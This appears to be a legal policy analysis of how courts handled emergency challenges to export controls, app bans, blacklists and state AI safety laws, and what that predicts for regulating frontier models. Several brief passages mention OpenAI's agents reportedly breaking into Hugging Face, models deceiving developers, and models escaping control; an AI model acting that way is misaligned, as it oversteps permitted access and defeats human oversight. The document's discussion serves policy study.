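In 2018 the State Department reversed its position and settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let it publish its files and paying almost $40,000 towards its costs. On 30 July, eight states and the District of Columbia sued the department in Seattle. Judge Robert Lasnik issued a TRO the next day, before the group's planned launch on 1 August, and granted a preliminary injunction on 27 August. He found that the department had probably broken the law by failing to notify Congress first, and that it had not properly explained why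 it no longer considered the files dangerous. Some files had already been online for several days, so the order slowed their spread but did not stop it.

Within a day, the states had persuaded Judge Robert Lasnik to restore a national-security restriction on files for 3D-printed guns, which no plaintiff has managed against a frontier AI developer. But they may not be able to do it again. When the government later moved most of these files from the State Department's control to Commerce's, Lasnik blocked that change too. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed him by two votes to one, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Export law's exemption from judicial review covers decisions to loosen controls as well as decisions to tighten them, so a state that thought Commerce had lifted controls on a dangerous model too early would probably lose in court.

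### WeChat and TikTok

On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to ban certain dealings with two Chinese apps, WeChat and TikTok, starting on 20 September. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which, unlike the export act, leaves ordinary judicial review in place.

A group of WeChat users, not the company that owns the app, sued to stop the ban. Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked it on 19 September, the day before it was due to start. She found that the ban raised serious First Amendment questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. She also found that the government had plenty of evidence about China in general but little about WeChat, and that it could have tried a narrower measure, such as banning the app from official devices. In October, the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend her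 order.

TikTok itself sued in Washington, DC. Judge Carl Nichols blocked the ban on new downloads on 27 September, nine days after the company sued and hours before the ban was due to start. He relied on the emergency act's exceptions for informational materials and personal communications. In December he blocked the remaining restrictions, partly because Commerce had not properly considered alternatives. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, so no appeals court gave a final ruling on them.

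Congress then passed its own restriction in April 2024, giving TikTok's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. If the owner did not sell by then, app stores and hosting companies could no longer support the app. The law required any challenge to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the law on 6 December 2024 and refused to suspend it a week later.

TikTok asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction on 16 December 2024. The justices instead agreed to decide the full case and heard arguments on 10 January. They unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. They assumed that the law limited speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's concern about China collecting data on 170 million American users did not depend on what those users watched. They deferred to Congress's prediction of the danger and relied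 only on public evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not used secret evidence that TikTok could not answer.

TikTok and the fear of Chinese control over it had changed little between 2020 and 2025, but by 2025 the government had an act of Congress, years of negotiation with the company, and a much fuller public record. Courts would probably defer in the same way to a federal licensing law for frontier models if Congress had gathered evidence about particular capabilities. The final ruling came 32 days after the emergency request, so a fixed start date can lead courts to decide a case quickly rather than just suspend the law.

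The victory had little immediate effect. TikTok was offline for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly told officials not to enforce the law until a sale went through in January 2026. A president who disliked a safety law could also decline to enforce it, and *Heckler* would make that decision hard to challenge.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency act does not authorize tariffs. Two trial courts had reached that result in May 2025, but the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months while it appealed. Judges sometimes read emergency powers narrowly, but a challenger who wins early may get no relief until the appeals are over.

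### Chinese companies on a military blacklist

In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and other electronics, as a company tied to the Chinese military. The listing would bar Americans from buying its shares starting 15 March. Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a preliminary injunction on 12 March, 42 days after Xiaomi sued.

The Pentagon's short explanation relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a Chinese government award for entrepreneurs that its founder had received. Contreras noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that hundreds of other business leaders had received the same award. He did not think the deference courts ordinarily give on national security could make up for such weak evidence.

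In May he also protected Luokung, a mapping company, three days before the restrictions on its shares were due to start. The Pentagon had listed it under a misspelled name and had to list it again, according to *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*, by the law firm Steptoe. Also in May, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list. Steptoe thought the Xiaomi order gave companies a solid basis for challenging such designations. A year later, *Changji* showed that a company's prospects in court depend heavily on which list it is on, because the Pentagon's list was open to ordinary review and Commerce's was not.

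The Pentagon has done better in court since Congress replaced the old list with a broader one. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, sued in 2024, and the Pentagon withdrew the company's listing and issued a new one with fuller reasons. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing in July 2025. In September 2025 he also upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. He rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons but found the rest sufficient under the new list's broader definition. DJI appealed.

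An agency that loses an emergency ruling because its record contains too little evidence can compile a stronger record, and Congress can give it broader statutory authority. The 2021 injunctions helped Xiaomi and Luokung but did little to limit the Pentagon's power to act against other companies later.

### Predicting the fate of an order against one AI model

| Case | Source of power | Public evidence | Main claim | Early ruling |
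|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 1997 | Export regulations | General concern about encryption | Speech | Granted, then suspended after 15 days |
| Defense Distributed, 2015 | Arms-export rules and a letter to one group | Danger of permanent spread | Speech | Refused |
| States' suit over gun files, 2018 | Settlement with one group | Unexplained change of mind | Improper procedure | Granted |
| WeChat, 2020 | Emergency order against one app | Little about the app itself | Users' speech | Granted |
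| TikTok, 2020 | Emergency order against one app | Alternatives not considered | Limits in the statute | Granted |
| Xiaomi and Luokung, 2021 | Pentagon listing | Very thin | Weak evidence | Granted |
| Changji, 2021–22 | Commerce listing under the export act | Not reviewed | Limits in the statute | Refused |
| TikTok, 2024–25 | Act of Congress naming TikTok | Full public record | Speech | Refused, then law upheld |

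The source of the government's power predicts these results better than the seriousness of the alleged danger. WeChat, TikTok in 2020, Xiaomi and Luokung all challenged executive branch decisions made under statutes that allowed ordinary review, and all four won early orders. Changji lost because the export act rules out that kind of review, and TikTok lost once Congress had written the restriction itself. Weak government evidence helped challengers only where the judge could review it.

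The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic fit this pattern reasonably well. Both were open to judicial review, and Anthropic won early relief only under the narrower statute. The retaliation finding in that case, covered in Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, rested on the Constitution, so a similar claim could also succeed against an export letter. Rozenshtein reports that officials apparently had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the Fable letter. A judge might see this as evidence of retaliation.

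An is-informed letter to one AI developer applies at once, whereas all four successful challenges won injunctions before the restrictions took effect. WeChat's users had 45 days between the President's order and the ban, and Xiaomi and Luokung each had 60 days between their listings and the restrictions. The judges in the four cases only had to keep things as they were, but a developer challenging a letter would be asking a judge to restore foreign access to a model that officials had called dangerous. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the Fable and Mythos controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Of the four injunctions, only TikTok's in 2020 came faster than that, counting from the day the company sued.

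An export letter restricting one model would therefore probably survive an emergency challenge based only on the statute. This prediction is fairly strong in Washington, DC, where *Changji* and the FedEx ruling bind trial judges. It is somewhat weaker elsewhere, although the Ninth Circuit's 2021 ruling on gun files suggests that western judges would also respect the exemption. If Commerce or the President used the emergency act instead, the developer would have about an even chance or better of winning, unless the public record was much stronger than it was for WeChat.

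Any prediction about a speech or retaliation claim against an export letter deserves little confidence because it rests on only eight disputes, which exclude companies that could get what they wanted by negotiating, as Anthropic did. A frontier developer would also differ from Changji, a foreign company accused of forced labour, because it would have millions of American customers and some strong evidence about its own product. The developer's best chance would be a suit in San Francisco over a hosted model, with proof that officials had not restricted a rival's equally capable model.

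## What counts of injunctions and case durations show

Eight disputes are too few to show how often judges grant early orders. Researchers have studied thousands of injunction rulings, but usually to answer other questions. Many of the counts cover universal injunctions, also called nationwide injunctions.

### Universal injunctions by administration

*Appendix for District Court Reform*, published in 2024 by student editors of the Harvard Law Review, counts universal injunctions from 1963 to the end of 2023. The editors started from a Justice Department list obtained through a freedom of information request and added cases from legal databases. Judges issued two universal injunctions before 1983 and then a dozen or fewer under each president until Donald Trump, according to ABA Journal's *Which judges are most likely to issue nationwide injunctions*. The latest official count is in the Congressional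 Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026).

| President | Justice Department, to February 2020 | Harvard Law Review, to end of 2023 | Congressional Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 12 | 6 | – |
| Barack Obama | 19 | 12 | – |
| Donald Trump, first term | 55 | 64 | 86 |
| Joe Biden | – | 14 | 28 |
| Donald Trump, second term to 27 June 2026 | – | – | 50 |

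The figures differ partly because no law defines the term. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2025 that no single count can be definitive. The Harvard editors assigned each injunction to the president whose administration made the blocked policy, while the research service used the president in office when the judge ruled. The service also counts cases rather than policies, so a policy that three judges blocked appears three times. Still, the Justice Department and the Harvard editors both found a steep rise in Trump's first term.

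The Harvard editors also found that Democratic appointees issued more than nine in ten of the injunctions against Trump's first-term policies, and Republican appointees issued all 14 against Biden's. Challengers to a federal policy can often choose among many courts, so a high count partly reflects how well they choose. A developer challenging a state law has less choice, because it will normally have to sue in that state.

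These counts provide little direct evidence about AI. The Congressional Research Service searched a legal database for "nationwide" near "injunction" and checked news reports and websites that track litigation. It included temporary restraining orders as well as preliminary and permanent injunctions, but only those against the federal government, so an order blocking New York's RAISE Act would not count. A court's suspension or vacatur of a federal AI rule would not count either, unless the judge also issued an injunction. Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon is missing because it protected only one company.

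Most of the 50 cases from Trump's second term concern federal spending, the dismantling of agencies, immigration and elections. A Kentucky bank's challenge to a federal rule on sharing customers' financial data is the case most like a developer's suit against a safety rule.

### What has replaced universal injunctions

The Supreme Court restricted universal injunctions in *CASA* on 27 June 2025. Judges issued 34 in the five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after it. The monthly rate fell by about 80 percent, from 6.5 to 1.3.

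*CASA* probably caused only part of that fall. Trump signed 164 executive orders in the months before the ruling and 104 in the year after it, so there was less to challenge. Universal injunctions per hundred executive orders fell from about 21 to about 15, a drop of just over a quarter. The comparison is rough, since many injunctions concern other kinds of policy and some of the later ones blocked older orders.

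Of the 34 earlier injunctions, 14 were still in force a year after *CASA*. Higher courts or trial judges had cancelled five, but only one of those decisions relied even partly on *CASA*. In three cases the plaintiffs obtained an injunction for a nationwide class, though the Supreme Court suspended one of them. Judges narrowed two other injunctions to the named plaintiffs. In two more cases, the trial judge ended the litigation by vacating the agency's action, which stops a policy for everyone even without an injunction.

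Several lower courts have refused to extend *CASA* to class actions or to the suspension and vacatur of agency rules. The Congressional Research Service thinks some plaintiffs have switched to these routes but says more study would be needed to measure how many. If switching is common, judges have lost less power than the drop from 34 to 16 suggests.

### How often judges grant early orders

Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions* describes more than 12,000 federal orders on preliminary injunctions in general. Judges denied 63 percent of the requests outright and, on average, ruled about two months after the request.

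Environmental suits are a somewhat closer comparison because they often challenge government decisions. *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017), a law firm's study in the Environmental Law Reporter, found that judges granted 29 percent of requests. It grouped the federal circuits by how they read *Winter*, the 2008 naval sonar case. Courts that kept a sliding scale matched the 29 percent average, according to a summary on LexBlog. Courts that had not settled how to read *Winter* granted requests most often, and Washington, DC, was the hardest place to win.

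Despite these figures, a developer with a middling case might do better in California, under the Ninth Circuit's lenient test. If a lenient test encourages people with weaker cases to ask for an injunction, the success rate can stay the same even though the test improves each plaintiff's chances.

Success also depends heavily on the type of claim. NetChoice won most of its requests for injunctions against state laws on online platforms, usually on free-speech grounds. A developer challenging a safety framework law would make a similar claim, so its chances could be well above 29 percent. But NetChoice picked laws it expected to defeat, and some of its wins did not survive appeal.

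### How long the AI cases took

The table gives the time to the first ruling, or agreed halt, in five disputes over government restrictions on AI companies. It compares the time from the complaint with the 153 days between two releases of Anthropic's leading public model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

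| Case | First result | Days from complaint | Days from request | Share of the 153 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic v. Department of War, San Francisco | Injunction granted, 26 March 2026 | 17 | 17 | 11% |
| X.AI v. Weiser, Colorado | Enforcement halted by agreement, 27 April 2026 | 18 | 3 | 12% |
| Anthropic v. Department of War, D.C. Circuit | Stay refused, 8 April 2026 | 30 | 28 | 20% |
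| X.AI v. Ellison, Minnesota | Injunction refused, 4 September 2026 | 39 | 37 | 25% |
| X.AI v. Bonta, California | Injunction refused, 4 March 2026 | 65 | 47 | 42% |

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) dates the California ruling to 4 March, but Bloomberg Law dates it to 5 March, so the 47 days are approximate. The Colorado request was joint, and Proskauer's *Major developments put Colorado’s AI law on ice ahead of implementation* dates it to 24 April. The table omits xAI's request for a temporary restraining order in Minnesota, which the judge denied two days after xAI made it.

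Judges ruled on the four contested requests in 17 to 47 days, faster than the two-month average for federal courts. Even the slowest ruling came well before the next Fable model. A rule suspended only while a judge considered a request would thus miss at most one leading model.

The delay is longer when an early order stays in place until final judgment. The San Francisco case took 171 days to reach judgment, and the D.C. Circuit case took 200 even though the court expedited it. If either court had suspended a safety rule at the start of its case, the suspension would have lasted longer than the period when Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest Fable model. xAI's appeal in California was still undecided on 28 November after 256 days, 1.7 times as long as that period.

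Five months may be too long a measure. Anthropic also released Opus 5 during the summer, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls it cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. If a law requires a risk summary for every new frontier model, as New York's does, developers could skip more than one summary during a suspension of two or three months.

The public can also lose less than the length of a court order suggests. By 5 December the Colorado halt had lasted 222 days, more than one model generation, but it had not yet stopped any enforcement, because the state replaced the original law before it took effect. Colorado may lose about ten weeks of enforcement in early 2027, roughly half a generation.

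### Why the AI cases cannot give a rate

Anthropic won one of the four contested requests in the table, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from below 1 percent to about 81 percent. In October the Eighth Circuit halted Minnesota's law during xAI's appeal. Counting that as a win for xAI makes it two wins out of four, with an interval of 7 to 93 percent. Both intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the cases were unrelated. Two of the requests came from xAI, and the other two came from Anthropic over the same dispute with the Pentagon.

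Companies also choose which rules to challenge. Nobody appears to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws, so those laws aren't counted in any success rate. Developers may have held back because they expected to lose, because the duties are light or because a lawsuit would look bad. Each explanation would lead to a different forecast for the next, stricter law. Many rules could also be delayed even if courts enjoin few contested AI laws, because legislators may postpone or weaken their bills before anyone sues.

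A count of injunctions can miss a halted law. It would record zero for Colorado, although the order in *X. AI LLC v. Philip J. Weiser* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) protects every company from enforcement. A useful dataset on AI rules would record how many days each rule was out of force and why, whether or not a judge had ruled on the law's validity.

### Whether the early winner usually wins in the end

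Figures on how often parties who win early relief go on to win the case, which Justice Kennedy found missing in 2009, are still hard to find, but the Congressional Research Service's list allows a partial check. Of the 34 universal injunctions before *CASA*, 33 began as TROs or preliminary injunctions. By 30 June 2026, the plaintiffs had won a final ruling in at least nine of those cases. Three of the nine concerned Trump's order on birthright citizenship, which the Supreme Court struck down that day, and some of the others were still on appeal.

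Courts had suspended or cancelled the early order in eight cases, though three of those decisions were only stays. The remaining 16 cases were undecided or had ended without a ruling, four of them because the government agreed to drop the policy. The early winners were therefore ahead, but not by enough for an early order to reliably predict the final outcome. The sample is also unusual because it consists of lawsuits over one president's policies.

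The Supreme Court accounts for many of the reversals. It sided with the administration in more than 75 percent of emergency disputes over second-term policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026). The government chooses which losses to take to the Court, so this figure doesn't measure how often lower judges err. There are also few such cases. Of the 130 emergency applications SCOTUSblog counted in the 2024–25 term, 49 concerned executions and 32 were refiled, leaving 49 others.

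Scholars disagree about how much weight to give an early ruling. Some consider it a good preview of the final outcome because the judge has read both sides' arguments and many disputes depend on a question of law that a trial would not change. The 2024 federal net neutrality case, in which a second panel confirmed the first panel's prediction, supports this view. The argument is weaker when the outcome depends on facts, as it may in xAI's California case.

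Agreement between the early and final rulings may not prove that the early one was right. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, warns that a judge who has predicted the winner in writing may be reluctant to change course. Lynch therefore prefers that judges ask only whether a case raises "serious questions", so they need not commit to a prediction. The two Anthropic cases are consistent with this worry, since Judge Lin ruled for the company at both stages and the same panel in Washington ruled against it at both stages. But Judge Henderson, who voted to refuse the stay, dissented from the final ruling, so a judge's early vote does not always determine the final one.

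Kim's *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking* models what happens when the parties can settle. A plaintiff who loses the early ruling has less bargaining power and tends to accept a poor settlement, which leaves a wrong refusal uncorrected. A plaintiff who wins tends to go on to trial, where a wrong injunction can be corrected. Kim concludes that judges who want to clear their dockets may refuse too many injunctions.

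The model's prediction about wrong injunctions doesn't fit AI rules well. California settled with X Corp. over social media reports, so no trial tested the early ruling. A state can also repeal or rewrite a law instead of defending it. Even when a trial corrects a wrong injunction, developers may have released and replaced several AI models before the rule returns.

Kim's warning about refusing injunctions applies better to suits that ask judges to restrict developers. In his model, companies that expect judges to refuse injunctions take less care to avoid harm. If Florida lost its request for an injunction against OpenAI and settled for a small sum, other developers would have less reason to fear a similar suit.

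Bray (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a preliminary injunction lets a court coerce someone before deciding that they did anything wrong. Judges readily order damages or permanent injunctions, but only after such a finding. Refusing to block a safety rule is coercive too, though, because the developer must then obey a law that may turn out to be invalid. The best protection against either mistake is a quick final ruling. At the pace of the San Francisco case, a wrong early ruling on a safety rule would last about as long as one generation of models.

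## How lawmakers, agencies and companies act in anticipation of lawsuits

A quick final ruling limits the damage after somebody has sued. Legislators can act earlier by writing a law that gives a judge little reason to suspend it, and officials can stay out of court by asking companies for promises. A count of injunctions would not include either tactic. The evidence for them is in statutes, drafts and conduct, which seldom reveal motives. A clause that would help in court may be there because a lobbyist asked for it or a governor threatened a veto.

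### Writing a law that is hard to suspend

The state AI laws that drew suits had provisions that were easy to challenge. California's training-data law has no exception for trade secrets and covers systems released as far back as 2022. Colorado's first law required developers to guard against discriminatory results, so xAI could argue that it would have to re-engineer its models' answers. Minnesota's ban on fake nude images has no exception for consent. By contrast, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets, require published risk summaries only for new or substantially modified models, and do not dictate what a model may say. These and several other clauses would help a state's lawyers at an early hearing.

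| Drafting choice | Example | Argument it weakens | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish | Taking of property, irreparable harm | Readers cannot check what is missing |
| Private reports | Summaries of risks from internal use go to a state office | Compelled speech | The public learns little |
| Revenue threshold | Heaviest duties start above $500 million a year | Ruinous compliance costs | Smaller developers escape most duties |
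| Late start | Illinois audits begin in 2028 | Urgency | Eighteen months without audits |
| Severability clause | If one duty falls, the others survive | Attack on the whole act | Very little |
| Legislative findings | Leading developers already publish safety frameworks | Irreparable harm | The state commits itself to a modest purpose |

Of the provisions that anticipate lawsuits, those allowing redaction probably matter most. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that redacts a trade secret must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full document for five years. The developer would have a hard time convincing a judge that publication will destroy a secret it is allowed to redact. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* gives auditors the unredacted documents but lets the developer require them to read the documents on its premises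 without taking notes. The developer must send the state the redacted copy of the audit report, so the law partly protects the secrets from the state as well.

The Illinois act requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit findings, a phrase that xAI attacked as vague in court in California. The act also lists what the auditor's full report must contain, which should be enough to answer that objection, since Judge Bernal accepted a similar list.

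A delayed effective date is a less certain protection for a law. If a developer sues at once, the harm looks distant, and if the developer waits, it looks slow to act. But the delay also gives a well-organized opponent time to gather evidence and win an order before the law takes effect, when the judge need only preserve the status quo. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* moved the RAISE Act's start from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027. Illinois more usefully started its disclosure duties a year before its audits, so a challenge to the audits need not hold up the rest.

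The findings at the start of SB 53 read almost as if they were written to defend the law in court. One is that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, and New York's legislature copied it nearly word for word. A state could cite that finding against a claim of irreparable harm, much as the broadband industry's own assurances counted against it in the California net neutrality case.

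Another, weaker finding says only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks. A leaked version of the December 2025 executive order, reproduced in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismissed SB 53 as resting on "purely speculative suspicion". All three states passed their laws before it became public in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A legislature drafting findings today could cite that attack, as 26 attorneys general did in a September letter to Congress.

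SB 53 also shows that a legislature can write its own test for early court orders. When a safety employee alleges that a developer punished them for reporting a danger, the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The judge must also consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence, and may not suspend the order during an appeal. The act gives the attorney general no similar way to get an early order. It provides only civil penalties for violations of the framework and reporting duties, so the state cannot use it to stop a release. A developer that faces a $1 million fine but not a blocked release has much less reason to rush to court.

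Cautious drafting also reduces the information the state receives. Under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk is a separate reportable incident. The Hugging Face break-in apparently hurt nobody, so unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way, the company may have had no duty under the act to report it. Developers' reports stay confidential, but the public will see anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

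Fear of lawsuits explains only some of this restraint, and politics could have produced the same laws even without preliminary injunctions. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, before anyone could sue. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) reports that critics had called that bill heavy-handed and that SB 53 passed easily a year later, by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate. New York amended its act to match California's more closely, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates.

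The federal government's choice of targets fits the idea that lightly drafted laws are less likely to be challenged. Axios' *AI+ Government* expected in March 2026 that the California and New York frontier laws would be the first targets. However, the signed executive order named only Colorado's law, and the Justice Department has since joined suits in Colorado and Minnesota. Colorado's discrimination rules also made its law a better political target for the administration, so the wording of California's SB 53 may only partly explain the choice.

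Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three acts as sharing a core regulatory template, which has a drawback. If an appeals court struck down one state's framework duty, lawyers could use the same argument against the other two. A ruling upholding the duty would make the other two easier to defend.

### Developers that backed the laws

Some of the companies these laws cover supported them. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315 while trade groups criticized it, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

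A developer that has praised a law would have trouble claiming under oath that complying with it causes irreparable harm, because the state would cite that praise in court. The developer might even join the defence, as some carmakers did in *Diamond*. Public support from the two best-known laboratories therefore makes a suit by either unlikely, at least against the current text.

But the support came with changes to the bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. A developer that sued over the audits could hardly have hoped to win much more from a preliminary injunction than a year's delay and better protection for its proprietary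 information. So a rule that no one challenges in court may still have been delayed or weakened.

Support from two companies doesn't bind the rest. Google and Meta both belong to NetChoice, which could sue on their behalf.

### What the lawsuit changed in Colorado

Colorado replaced its AI law five weeks after xAI sued, before any judge had considered whether the original was lawful. The lawsuit appears to have prompted the change. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, which both xAI and the Justice Department had attacked, and relies more on telling people when an automated system affects a decision about them.

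The dates suggest that Colorado legislators were already moving to revise the state's AI law before xAI sued. Governor Jared Polis publicly expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and he asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025, more than seven months before the suit, they postponed its start from February to June 2026. A working group convened by the governor published a proposed replacement in March 2026, also before the suit. The legislative session had to end by mid-May and the old law was due to start on 30 June, so legislators had to act that spring whether or not xAI sued.

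California and Minnesota, which xAI also sued, are a rough comparison. Neither has rewritten its law, and the one state of the three that did was already working on a new text.

The suit probably affected the bargaining and the timetable more than the substance of the rewrite, which was mostly under way. Once the state had agreed to the court order halting enforcement, companies no longer had to fear the old law taking effect if talks failed, which weakened anyone holding out for stricter terms. Because the halt extends to the new law, the litigation seems to have given the industry more time as well as a stronger bargaining position.

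### Promises in place of rules

The federal government has mostly avoided writing rules that a court could suspend. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on model testing relies on developers' cooperation. Katherine Forrest, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, traces the order to April, when Anthropic said it had a model too powerful to release to the general public.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the President. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

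A judge can block very little in a voluntary commitment. An injunction stops officials from enforcing a requirement, and no official enforces these commitments. Ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act requires a final agency action, which a company's own commitment is not. The signatories joined by choice, and an outsider who thought the commitments too strict or too lax would have to show that the government, rather than the company, caused the injury. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed to show this.

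Two kinds of lawsuit remain possible. A company could claim that officials coerced it, though that would mean breaking with the government. Customers could claim that rival companies agreed to restrain trade, as chatbot subscribers already have over talk of a slowdown. The accord's reported terms would give customers a weak case, because each company organizes its own safety work and none promises to hold back a product.

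The administration had other reasons to prefer promises to binding rules. It opposes most regulation of AI, no statute clearly lets an agency license models, and promises can be signed quickly. A president who wanted binding rules would probably need Congress to act first, so the legal obstacles and the political preference both favor promises. It is hard to say which had more influence.

The government loses any means of making a company keep its word. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) predicts that competition will push companies toward the least restrictive terms on offer. OpenAI's reported pause in training is a fair counterexample, because the company stopped faster than any court could have ordered it to, though it can resume whenever it likes.

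State law can turn some promises into duties, however. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI wrote the outside auditor into its framework and then hired no one, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI could avoid this by leaving the auditor out, or by deleting the commitment later and publishing a justification within 30 days. It could still be penalized for materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to promise more in Washington than they put in their frameworks.

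Auditors are due under the accord a year earlier than under the Illinois act, but the act defines an audit and requires the auditor to report any material deviation from the act. If a judge suspended the Illinois audits, companies that had kept to the accord would still have auditors, though those auditors might not publish anything.

Companies' promises to a government that can punish them are also less voluntary than they look. The companies signed three months after the Commerce Department had used an unpublished letter to force Anthropic to switch off two models. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that two free-market critics of AI regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, objected that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". They expected companies to delay new models as a result. If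 they are right, informal pressure can slow a release just as a rule would, but without a hearing.

### Who has to go to court first

Congress could replace this pressure with a formal power to stop a dangerous model. The main proposals differ over whether the government must go to court to stop a model or the company must go to court to lift a government order, which determines whether the model is stopped while the judge considers the case.

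| Design | The model during the case | Who has to sue | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Not yet released | Developer | A slow or hostile agency holds back a safe model |
| Agency order | Withdrawn at once | Developer | Officials use the threat to extract other concessions |
| Court order | Still available | Government | The harm happens before officials can prove the risk |

Supporters of a licence can say that it puts the burden on the developer, which knows the most about the model, has the test results and has a strong financial reason to produce them quickly. Under the other two designs, officials must first find out that something is wrong. A licence is also the only one of the three that works for published weights, since nobody can recall them. The best objection is that the government officials who recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute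 could, with a licensing power, have left its next application undecided.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours.

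The draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The draft would also require the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that it doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model alone. In terms of Posner's formula, the draft would require the judge to count the harm on only one side. A sensible judge would count the other side anyway, because the government's whole case is about that harm, but the omission could decide a close case.

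The word "imminent" seems a bigger problem. A model that helps someone make a pathogen over eight months creates a grave risk, but not an imminent one in any ordinary sense. But under *Winter*, a federal agency must prove that harm is *likely*, and a judge might read "imminent risk" as a lower standard. So Commerce would not obviously do worse under the draft than in an ordinary lawsuit. It would certainly do worse than it did with its letter to Anthropic, which did not require a judge.

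*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the design. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that the aim was to let courts act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace and chemical hazards. The comparison holds for workplace hazards. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Department must go to a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the employer.

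Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replies that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake about a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants a formal mechanism for officials to take the model down first and argue afterwards, with a quick way for the developer to challenge the decision. He says this already happens, but only in "a terrible ad hoc fashion", as with Fable 5. His approach also has a precedent in American law. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out on the spot, and the operator contests the order later.

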